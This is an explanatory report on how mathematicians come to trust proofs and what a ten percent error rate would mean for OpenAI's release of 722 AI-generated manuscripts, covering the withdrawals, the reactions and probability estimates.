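# Errors in AI-generated mathematics and public trust: what a ten percent error rate would do to a large release of results

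## How a mathematical claim comes to be believed

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and some of those proofs are wrong. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one batch. Whether a release like that adds to knowledge more than it damages credibility depends partly on its *error rate*, the share of the released results whose proofs fail. The rate of one in ten used here is a useful assumption, not a measurement of any release. Its effect on trust would depend on how mathematicians come to believe one another's results, which they do with much less checking than outsiders tend to suppose.

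### From argument to theorem

A proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given what mathematicians already accept. For example, we can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Every odd number is an even number plus 1, so the sum of two odd numbers is two even numbers plus 2, which is even. This argument covers infinitely many pairs, which checking pairs one by one could never do. A statement that has a proof is called a theorem. A general statement can be refuted by a single case where it fails, called a counterexample.

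Research proofs are much harder to check than this, partly because they leave steps out. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and a large collection of referees' reports. Authors skip steps they consider routine, because a proof with every step written down would be too long to follow. But a step that one expert finds obvious can take another a week to work out, and a step the author skipped may contain a mistake.

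An author usually posts a new paper as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv before any journal has judged it. The author also submits it to a journal, whose editor asks a referee, an anonymous expert, for a report. Ideally the referee judges whether the result is new, correct and surprising, three criteria that *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) attributes to the mathematician Littlewood. The most prestigious journals first collect quick opinions on the paper's importance, and commission the slow check of correctness only if those are good. More than a year typically passes between preprint and publication. Other mathematicians then start using the result in their own work, and according to Greiffenhagen that is when most of the surviving mistakes come to light.

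### What a referee checks

Most mathematics editors ask for only one referee report on a paper, because refereeing is so laborious that a second reader seems a waste. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) recommends at least three. The people Greiffenhagen interviewed estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent fifty. One of them guessed that maybe five people in the world could read through all the details of certain papers.

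Referees check some parts of a proof more closely than others. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had worked on the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and simply believed the rest. The essay *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes how a referee who has seen a type of argument before may look only at the details most likely to cause trouble. Of 13 editors who answered a survey by Geist and colleagues, only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof.

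So the author mostly gets a plausibility check, and experts are rather good at those. They notice when a theorem looks too strong for the methods behind it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes one such check from the author's side. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined it without looking for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested a computer check instead. Months of work on that check confirmed the reviewer's suspicion by exposing a step that the manuscript had never proved.

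Most of the journals discussed in Greiffenhagen's interviews rank highly, and several editors thought that refereeing at lower-ranked journals is close to non-existent. One editor thought the opposite, because lower-ranked journals ask referees who get fewer requests and have more time.

### Trusting the author

All the editors agreed that the author is primarily responsible for correctness. The International Mathematical Union takes the same position and expects authors to be able to explain their article. In its ethical guidelines, the American Mathematical Society (2005) asks authors to correct or withdraw erroneous work and editors to accept a paper only if they are reasonably certain it is correct.

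Referees openly rely on an author's reputation. In an interview that Geist and colleagues reproduce, one mathematician imagined refereeing fifty pages by a famous colleague under time pressure, and said that you tend to believe the paper and tell yourself that the author is the one publishing it. An editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's paper gets. But a reputation holds only for the area in which an author has done good work, and an author who keeps publishing sloppy papers gets a bad one. An author's name on a paper is therefore evidence that someone understood the argument, believed it, and stood to lose by being wrong.

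Mathematicians can miss errors in work they have reason to trust. In *Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky (2014) described one of his papers, which several groups studied in seminars and used from 1993 onwards. A key lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) was false, and nobody noticed until 1999 or 2000, when Voevodsky found the mistake while lecturing on the material. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

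AI-generated manuscripts upset this arrangement even when their proofs are right. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, lists among the discipline's most important norms that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A person who prompts an AI system may be unable to do any of that. Jim Portegies, a mathematician interviewed in *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), points out that reviewers used to rely on authors for accuracy and could focus on relevance and value. Terence Tao told Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible writing used to give terrible mathematicians away, but that AI has broken that signal.

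Lean, a programming language Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, can replace part of this trust. Someone rewrites a theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code means the same as the claim in the paper. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem of number theory, as seventeen million lines of Lean written with the AI model Claude. As Fukui recounts, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers.

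### Kinds of error

Most mathematical manuscripts, whether written by people or machines, come without such a check, and their mistakes vary widely in how much damage they do. Suppose an author wants to show that any whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is also divisible by 12. The author writes that such a number is divisible by 4 and by 3, and that since 4 and 3 are both prime, it is divisible by 4 × 3. But 4 is not prime. The argument only requires that 4 and 3 have no common factor larger than 1, which is true, so replacing "are both prime" with "have no common factor larger than 1" fixes it. A mistake that someone can fix without changing the main claim is a *repairable error*.

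A *fatal error* leaves the claimed result without a proof. Suppose the author of a manuscript checks that the first million even numbers above 2 are each the sum of two primes, then declares that all the rest must be too. They may be, but the author has given no reason why, and rewording the manuscript won't supply one. Real cases can end in the same uncertainty. Bernstein's online list of retracted theorems includes one from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, whose author conceded eight years later, "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

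A flawed proof can lead to a true theorem or a false one. In the earlier example of numbers divisible by 4 and 6, a careless author might argue that they must be divisible by 4 × 6 = 24, and hence by 12. This would be a *true theorem with a bad proof*, because the numbers are all divisible by 12 but not all divisible by 24. If the author had instead published the claim about 24, it would have been a *false theorem*, with 12 as a counterexample. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper from a top journal at the last moment, after finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Someone else proved the result two years later, so his theorem was true even though his proof was wrong.

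It is easy to confuse an incorrect proof with a false theorem. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport apologised for telling audiences over ten years that a certain share of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when the evidence concerned incorrect proofs or theorems. False theorems also vary in how much they matter. *How to referee a math paper* reports from experience that a false theorem in a submitted paper typically just fails to express what its author meant and is simple to fix.

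Another case is the *correct proof wrongly called new*. An author proves that there is no largest prime number and announces a discovery, unaware that Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. This does not count towards the error rate because the proof is correct, but the claim to be new is false, and readers who learn this may well trust the author's next announcement less.

### What later proofs inherit

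Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not read. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians and identified three strategies for dealing with a published proof, one of which is to rely on the authority of others who have read it. Geist and colleagues conclude that the correctness of a new result depends on the refereeing of the papers it uses, of the papers those use, and so on.

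False findings also do harm in experimental science, but a team that builds on one has to collect new data, and if the data come out wrong, the team has a reason to look again. A deduction from a false theorem can proceed with no sign of trouble. Anyone who believes the false theorem about 24 can apply it to 12 and validly conclude that 12 divided by 24 is a whole number. That conclusion is obviously absurd, but in a research field the absurdity may be harder to see. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in abstract algebra with an erroneous proof. According to *Things I was surprised to learn are false*, a counterexample came in 2002, and Roos proved a corrected version, with an extra condition, in 2006.

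A small flaw can also cause a large loss. Voevodsky describes how another mathematician soon found a mistake in the proof of the first lemma of a groundbreaking 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. The replacement proof became public only in 1993 and needed thirty pages of complex argument in place of one paragraph.

Uncertainty compounds along such chains. If a proof borrows ten theorems, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. This overstates the risk for most of the literature, because papers that others build on get more readers and are more likely to be correct. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, whom Cook quotes in a blog post, calls most papers leaves in the web of knowledge, meaning that no one will ever use them to prove anything else. A result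 can also survive an error in a lemma it depends on. Voevodsky proved a weaker version of his false lemma, and it was enough for every application. But a large batch of new results has not been through any of this sorting, and on the day of release nobody knows which ones later proofs will use.

### Three audiences

Specialists, who work on a problem and could read a proof of it, have the least need to take a result on trust. They also know things that are never published. One editor could not get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned only at a party that people in the field doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake. Specialists who hear that a tenth of a batch is wrong can read the few manuscripts that matter to their own work.

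Other scientists mostly can't check a mathematical proof themselves, and neither can mathematicians from distant fields. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) points out that the knowledge needed to apply a theorem often differs considerably from the knowledge needed to understand its proof. A physicist who wants to use one result from a large release has to know whether that result is sound, and can't learn this from the overall error rate.

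The public learns of new mathematics mainly through announcements. In 1993 newspapers around the world reported that Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem some 350 years old. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, and Wiles took about another year to get around it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that AI companies now publicise results through press releases and blog posts before mathematicians can evaluate them, and that this misleads public opinion. It urges policymakers to consult experts rather than rely on such reports.

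The three groups can differ in how much they trust the same batch of results. Specialists might willingly search a batch full of failures for a few good ideas, while an engineer refuses to use any of it and a newspaper reader remembers only that the company had to retract something. At what error rate, and under what conditions, does a batch stop being worth believing for each group?

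## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its AI models. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a single sign error. OpenAI had warned that some of the results might have problems, so readers had to decide how much to trust them.

### How the release came about

In September OpenAI had announced that an internal model had produced many significant results, but gave no details. Many mathematicians were already unhappy with the AI companies, and nearly 8,000 had endorsed the statement "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". One of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, complained in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that high-profile results had been appearing on privately controlled websites with "abject levels of scholarship" and very little effort at presentation.

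OpenAI responded to the statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) was announced on 21 September at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to AGMAI, its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results.

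Hairer acknowledged that nine people can't represent all of mathematics and that AI companies can ignore their advice. He also expected the companies to spin whatever the group said. But he thought that mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain when nothing improved. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested.

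AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September. It reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people who answer such a survey probably feel more strongly about AI companies than most of their colleagues do.

The first recommendation is that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Capucci (2026) welcomed the recommendation in a social media post and agreed with AGMAI that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

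If a company carries on anyway, AGMAI says a mathematician who fully understands the paper should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company has to document how the result came about, make the proof as readable as it can, and pay for the work of understanding it. AGMAI also wanted significant results released as soon as possible, and OpenAI published its manuscripts a week later.

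### What OpenAI published

The 722 manuscripts form 372 *result families*, each a group of manuscripts about one problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one problem in eleven led to a published result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found this extremely impressive, but pointed out that OpenAI's earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45 percent. Neither figure is an error rate, because a problem the model fails to solve adds nothing false to the literature if OpenAI publishes nothing about it.

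OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems, about 234, as fully solved. For another 27 percent, about 100 problems, the model solved special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can often test directly, regardless of how the model found them. Checking most of the other results requires following a long argument.

According to Leech and colleagues, the release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, and at least three results at the level of a Fields Medal. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 103 of the families, which contain 188 manuscripts. In one family, the model shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if any two points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Another concerns multiplying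 two n × n grids of numbers, called matrices. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the new bound is roughly n^2.25. Researchers in many fields could cite such a bound without reading its proof.

About 42 percent of the results (roughly 156 of the 372) came with a complete proof in Lean, leaving around 216 without one. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its repository that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This warning was fair, but it doesn't help readers decide which of the 216 to doubt.

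When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed for the other 156 that each formalized statement says the same thing as the claim in the paper, a property called *statement fidelity*.

### One wrong sign

OpenAI announced the three withdrawals on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn manuscript.

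"Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", one of the manuscripts, concerns the Hodge conjecture, which the geometer William Hodge presented in 1950. The conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians describe such a shape partly by its *cohomology classes*, which roughly record its holes and the surfaces inside it. A class is *algebraic* if it comes from smaller shapes, also defined by polynomial equations, within the larger one. Every algebraic class passes a certain test, and any class that passes it is a *Hodge class*. The conjecture is that every Hodge class is algebraic.

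Weil classes are an obvious place to look for an exception to the Hodge conjecture. Cao recounts in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that in the 1960s David Mumford found Hodge classes on a four-dimensional shape that he could not build from the simplest algebraic ones. André Weil, who had doubts about the conjecture, realised that Mumford's shape belonged to a family of shapes with the same property. The title of the withdrawn manuscript amounts to a claim that Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes are algebraic, as the conjecture predicts.

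One wrong sign can destroy a proof like this. The real argument is far more technical, but a simple example shows how. Suppose an author constructs an object by dividing by a number, calculated as 3 + 3 = 6. If the second 3 should have had a minus sign, the number is 3 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero is impossible, so the construction fails and later papers can't rely on the object. Other sign errors are harmless. If an author writes 5 instead of −5 but uses only the fact that the number isn't zero, the sign can be corrected without changing the rest of the proof.

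The withdrawal removed a reason to believe the claim about Weil classes, but OpenAI's fatal error does not mean that the claimed results are false. If the claim about Weil classes were false, the Hodge conjecture would be false too, which would be much bigger news than the original manuscript.

A complete Lean proof of the same argument would have caught the mistake. Without one, the error apparently went unnoticed for more than two weeks between the manuscript's date, 18 September, and its publication. It then lasted less than a day in public, whereas Voevodsky's false lemma lasted at least six years. But many specialists care about the Hodge conjecture, so a manuscript claiming progress on it was likely to get early attention. A similar mistake in a manuscript that interests only a handful of people could survive much longer.

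OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists the changes as repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a correction to an outdated citation. These vary a lot in seriousness. A repaired proof means the original had a gap, while an outdated citation doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. A corrected statement could be anything from a fixed typo to a theorem that covers fewer cases than first claimed. So it would be wrong to count all 14 as repairable errors.

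On 10 October, Leech and colleagues still counted three withdrawals and 14 repaired manuscripts, and said that repairs are normal in research at this level. The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, far below the hypothetical ten percent. But that figure is a minimum for the share with fatal errors, because only four days had passed and mistakes in ordinary papers can take years to surface.

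### How far OpenAI followed the advice

OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied the release, that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and public recommendations. It followed some of them much more closely than others.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea | Promised better citations in future releases |
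| Write each proof in the style of a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computation used |
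| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly what has been formalized | Published complete Lean proofs for about 42 percent of results and promised more |
| Reveal how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Published statistics on the problems attempted, about 4,000 in all |
| Fund the work of understanding the results, and let existing nonprofits distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |
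| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Called continued testing important, and said it was working to release the model |

The number of problems attempted is among the most useful things OpenAI disclosed. If one attempt in every hundred produced a wrong proof that looked good enough to publish, 4,000 attempts would produce 40 such proofs, or about 11 percent of the 372 published results. A reader who saw only the successes could not do this calculation. How OpenAI chose the problems also matters, because a model that attempts mostly hopeless problems has more chances to produce convincing wrong proofs for each correct one.

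OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model reached each result. Leech and colleagues criticised the company for publishing prompts for only ten proofs, and for calling the ten accompanying summaries "reasoning traces". For the other proofs, a reader can't tell how much help the model received or which steps it struggled with. Referees like to start where a proof is most likely to go wrong, and a summary of failed attempts would help them find that place. OpenAI did report that an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium product. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000.

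The choice of repository affects how far people can trust the error count. AGMAI wanted permanent identifiers, a record of every change and, ideally, somewhere for readers to comment. OpenAI set up procedures for revisions and citations, and it publicly listed the first withdrawals and corrections. But OpenAI controls the repository where it records the errors, and its reputation depends on how many there are. With an independent host, readers would not have to rely on OpenAI's word for the count.

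OpenAI broke no rule by publishing proofs that no computer had checked. AGMAI accepted that formalization could cause unacceptable delays, and in such cases asked only for a clear statement of what had and hadn't been formalized. A cautious company could have released the roughly 156 formalized results and held back the others until they were ready. That would probably have avoided the embarrassment of 7 October, but it would also have kept more than half of the results from mathematicians who might have been working on the same problems. AGMAI's first principle was that companies should not withhold significant results.

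Fairness is one reason for the request for money. Another is that if nobody at the company understands a proof, somebody else has to do the work that an author would normally do before posting it. AGMAI thought companies should pay for this work but not direct it. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) describes the proposal as grants and conferences run by outside nonprofit institutions, together with fair access to the technology so that science does not become a hierarchy of those who have it and those who don't.

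Hairer's worry about spin also looks reasonable in hindsight. Someone who read only OpenAI's post could easily think that a committee of eminent mathematicians had approved the release, although the committee had asked companies not to run this kind of project.

### Reactions

The harshest response came on 7 October from the Association for Human Mathematics, an independent group of professional mathematicians who see AI as a threat to mathematics and want to protect the field from it. The association said that mathematicians had not asked for this work, 金融界 reported, and called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power rather than scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, reposted the statement.

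None of these complaints depends on the proofs being wrong, and the association would presumably have objected just as strongly if all 722 manuscripts had been correct. But 金融界 put the sign error and Tao's repost in the same headline, and a reader who knew nothing else about the release would naturally think the boycott call was a reaction to bad mathematics. Errors may damage public trust more when people are already angry at the company for other reasons.

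Jake Boggan had spent 24 years, on and off, thinking about Barnette's conjecture, which says that on certain polyhedra you can always find a closed route along the edges that visits every corner exactly once. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Boggan described finding the conjecture in OpenAI's list as "supposedly proven" and feeling a distant sort of sadness, after thousands of hours that he had really enjoyed. If a proof like that later fails, people like Boggan will have felt that sadness for nothing, and they may be slower to believe the next announcement.

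Other people were delighted or impressed. Leech and colleagues wondered whether 6 October had been the biggest day in the history of mathematics. Admirers could point to results such as two algorithms listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, one for multiplying whole numbers and one for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Both take fewer than n log n steps for an input of size n.

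Many mathematicians had mixed feelings about AI's growing role in mathematics before they knew what the release contained. The day before the release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, called the growth of mathematical knowledge through AI extremely exciting, but wrote that it came "at a steep price" because it raised questions about authorship, credit and what mathematicians are for. They also saw AI as a way to repair and formalize the existing literature. The mathematician Ben Green told a Royal Society meeting that there could be a golden age of mathematics, but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

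In response to the withdrawals, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly, and withdrew papers that it couldn't repair. The spokesperson said the process was iterative, as it is with other research manuscripts.

This is a decent defence of the individual errors. Mathematicians do post preprints with mistakes in them, and OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts faster than most authors would have. But OpenAI's manuscripts differ from other research manuscripts in who checks them. An ordinary preprint usually comes from someone who has spent months with the argument and will be embarrassed if it fails. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on one day and invited the rest of the world to help check them. If refereeing each one took the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated for an average paper, reading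 the whole batch once would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours. That is three or four years of full-time work for one person, and very few people could referee more than a small part of the batch.

### What the Harvard summit proposed

Two weeks later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out their recommendations. Unlike the Association for Human Mathematics, they wanted lasting partnerships with AI companies, provided that the mathematical community guided those partnerships. They also wanted to preserve ways of contributing to mathematics that do not depend on AI tools.

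The participants proposed that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories, and they counted repositories for AI-generated results among the new places to publish. Curation would address a problem that OpenAI's warning left open. Someone who knows the subject could mark which results experts have read, which have a Lean proof and which are used in other manuscripts, so an outsider could look up a single theorem without judging all 722 manuscripts. Curators would be hard to find, because they need much the same expertise as referees, and mathematicians already struggle to find enough referees.

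The participants wanted formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction of reusable libraries. They thought that when a paper has several authors without clearly separate roles, those authors should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility". OpenAI's batch probably could not have met that standard on the day of its release.

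The participants also wanted to change what mathematicians get credit for. Credit now goes mainly to whoever proves a result first, which makes little sense when an AI system can produce the proof with relatively little human work. They recommended that universities recognise mathematicians who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into mathematics that people can read. They also wanted credit for partial progress and independent proofs, even when an AI system has obtained the same results. These changes would make it less risky for a young mathematician to spend six months working through one of OpenAI's manuscripts, which would currently be a risky career move, especially if the proof turned out to be wrong.

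## What a ten percent error rate would do to that release

Nobody knows how many of OpenAI's manuscripts contain a fatal error. The three withdrawals imply a minimum of 0.4 percent, but nobody reported how many manuscripts people had properly checked when OpenAI announced the withdrawals. Three failures among 30 checked manuscripts would suggest an error rate of ten percent, while three among 300 would suggest one percent.

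Suppose the true error rate is ten percent. This is unrelated to the model's success rate, which is also close to ten percent in TechSpot's figures (372 of roughly 4,000 problems).

### Seventy-two wrong manuscripts

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 result families and counted 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. At a ten percent error rate, about 72 of those manuscripts would contain errors.

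Those 72 wrong manuscripts are probably not spread evenly, because some manuscripts have a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI's figure of 42 percent refers to results, but if it also holds for manuscripts, about 300 have such a proof. If all 300 are right, the 72 wrong manuscripts are among the other 419, which gives those an error rate of 17 percent, or about one in six.

"Ten percent" might instead mean ten percent of the manuscripts that no computer has checked. In that case 42 of those 419 are wrong, or 6 percent of the whole batch. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but an error rate of ten percent for the whole batch would mean 30 more wrong manuscripts.

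The figure of 300 is uncertain. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), an article on a small French news site, gives 162 as the number of manuscripts verified in Lean. That would leave 557 manuscripts without a Lean proof, and if 72 of those were wrong, their error rate would be 13 percent. The site may have mistaken families for manuscripts, since 162 is close to 42 percent of the 372 families. But 300 could still be too high, because Lean code for a family doesn't always cover every manuscript in it. In one family of nine manuscripts, about fluid flows that can carry out any computation, Xie found Lean proofs only of supporting lemmas and none of the main paper.

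### A proof that rests on two others

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Whether one exists for solutions in fractions stayed open, and one of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that none does. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page manuscript depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either.

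If each of the three manuscripts has a 90 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the whole argument has a 73 percent chance of being right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If none of the three has a Lean proof, the 17 percent error rate is more relevant, and the chance drops to 57 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it has a limited effect here. At a ten percent error rate, whatever the dependence between the three manuscripts, the probability that the argument stands is between 70 percent, if no two of them ever fail together, and 90 percent, if all three always fail together.

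Xie found no Lean proof of the manuscript on 11 October, and there has been no sign of one since. On 19 November, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* that, to the best of their knowledge, the proof was "yet to be verified".

Sun (2026), however, treated the question as solved in an October preprint, *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, and announced the sharper result that no procedure works even for equations with 38 unknowns. A month later, in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns*, Sun (2026) still wrote that OpenAI had proved the theorem. In the same month, then, specialists in the same small field disagreed about whether the manuscript counted as a proof, and a reader from outside the field would have had little chance of working out who was right.

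OpenAI's manuscript prompted other researchers to look for a stronger result: an equation containing a number x that can be solved in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. With such an equation, any procedure for deciding whether equations can be solved in fractions would also answer Hilbert's original question about whole numbers, which is impossible. Pasten and Vidaux list two proofs that such an equation exists. They regard the one in Burungale's *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ* (2026) as safe to rely on, while several researchers are still checking the other, which AI generated. OpenAI's answer is therefore correct, even if its own proof turns out to have a fatal error.

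A second proof makes it much less likely that a theorem lacks a valid proof. Suppose OpenAI's argument has a 73 percent chance of being correct and a separate proof has a 90 percent chance. If their errors are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.27 × 0.1, or just under 3 percent. Sun used alternative sources in the November paper, which borrows from several recent preprints. Sun took a key estimate from Burungale instead of an earlier preprint, and pointed out that some of the other ingredients now have two sources.

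Few of the best-known results depend on other manuscripts in the release. Xie marked only two of the 38 families as depending on other OpenAI papers, although side results within a family often depend on its main manuscript. This count is rough, because Xie chose the families for their prominence and used the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 for the initial reading. But it suggests that errors spreading from one manuscript to another would add only modestly to the 72 wrong manuscripts.

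### One mistake, several withdrawals

The three withdrawals that Retraction Watch reported all came from one sign error. If every mistake invalidated three manuscripts, 72 wrong manuscripts would come from 24 mistakes.

If errors cluster, the expected number of wrong manuscripts is still 72, but the actual number is harder to predict. If each of the 719 manuscripts had an independent ten percent chance of being wrong, the number of wrong ones would fall between about 56 and 88 in 95 percent of cases. If the manuscripts came in groups of three that were either all correct or all wrong, the range would widen to about 45 to 99.

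Clustering also affects how bad the failures look. Three withdrawals in a day sound like three separate blunders, and a newspaper is unlikely to explain that they had one cause. Specialists can deal with a cluster more easily than with scattered errors, because they can follow the citations from a failed lemma to everything that uses it. This works only if the manuscripts state clearly what they depend on.

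Following citations would not uncover every shared error. Because the same model wrote all the manuscripts, it could misstate a published theorem in the same way in several of them, even if they address unrelated problems and never cite each other. Anyone who found one case would have good reason to search the whole repository for others.

### What a sample could settle

Checking a random sample of manuscripts could replace the assumed error rate with an estimate. If one in ten manuscripts is wrong, the probability that 29 random ones are all correct is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. To exclude a ten percent error rate at the conventional 95 percent confidence level, a checker therefore needs a sample of at least 29 manuscripts if none has a fatal error, or at least 46 if one does.

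At Greiffenhagen's eight to ten hours per paper, checking 29 manuscripts would take 232 to 290 hours, much less than reading the whole release. OpenAI could have paid for that before the release and published the result along with its warning. Showing that the error rate is below one percent would take much longer, because it requires 299 manuscripts without an error.

The sample has to be random, but mathematicians don't usually choose what to read at random. They start with famous problems in their own fields, and those manuscripts could easily be better or worse than the rest. The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every fatal error. If they notice only 80 percent, a true rate of ten percent looks like eight percent, and they need 36 clean manuscripts instead of 29.

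A checker who trusts the Lean proofs can learn more per hour by sampling only from the 419 manuscripts without one. If sixteen manuscripts sampled from that group contain no errors, the checker can rule out an error rate of 17 percent in the group. But even a sample with no errors can't show which of the unchecked manuscripts are wrong.

### What a reviewer could filter out

Someone has to check each manuscript to find the wrong proofs. We can assume, for illustration, that a reviewer, human or machine, catches 80 percent of wrong proofs and mistakenly flags 5 percent of right ones.

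Of the 72 wrong manuscripts among the 419, the reviewer catches about 58 and misses 14. Of the 347 right ones, the reviewer flags 17 and passes 330. That leaves 344 manuscripts, 14 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 17 percent to about 4 percent. If we add back the 300 with Lean proofs, the rate is about 2 percent.

Nearly a quarter of the 75 flagged manuscripts are correct. Discarding them all would waste some good mathematics, so it would be better to publish them with a warning or hold them back until someone has resolved the objections to them.

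The result depends heavily on how many wrong proofs the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches only half would let 36 through, and the error rate among the passed manuscripts would still be ten percent. Adding a second reviewer as good as the original would reduce the 14 errors the original missed to about three, if the two missed errors independently. They might not, because errors that survive a competent reading are probably well hidden, and the second reviewer can easily miss them too.

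### When release pays

A simple way to judge whether a batch with 72 wrong manuscripts is worth releasing is to assign each correct manuscript a value V and each wrong one a harm L. With an error rate e, the release does more good than harm if (1 − e)V is greater than eL, which means L must be less than (1 − e)/e times V. At a ten percent error rate, this ratio is 0.9/0.1, so L must be less than nine times V.

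| Manuscripts | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Release pays if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 719, with ten percent wrong | 647 | 72 | 10% | 9V |
| The 419 without Lean proofs, with all 72 errors among them | 347 | 72 | 17% | 4.8V |
| Those of the 419 that the reviewer passes | 330 | 14 | 4% | about 23V |
| All 719, with only a tenth of the 419 wrong | 677 | 42 | 6% | 16V |

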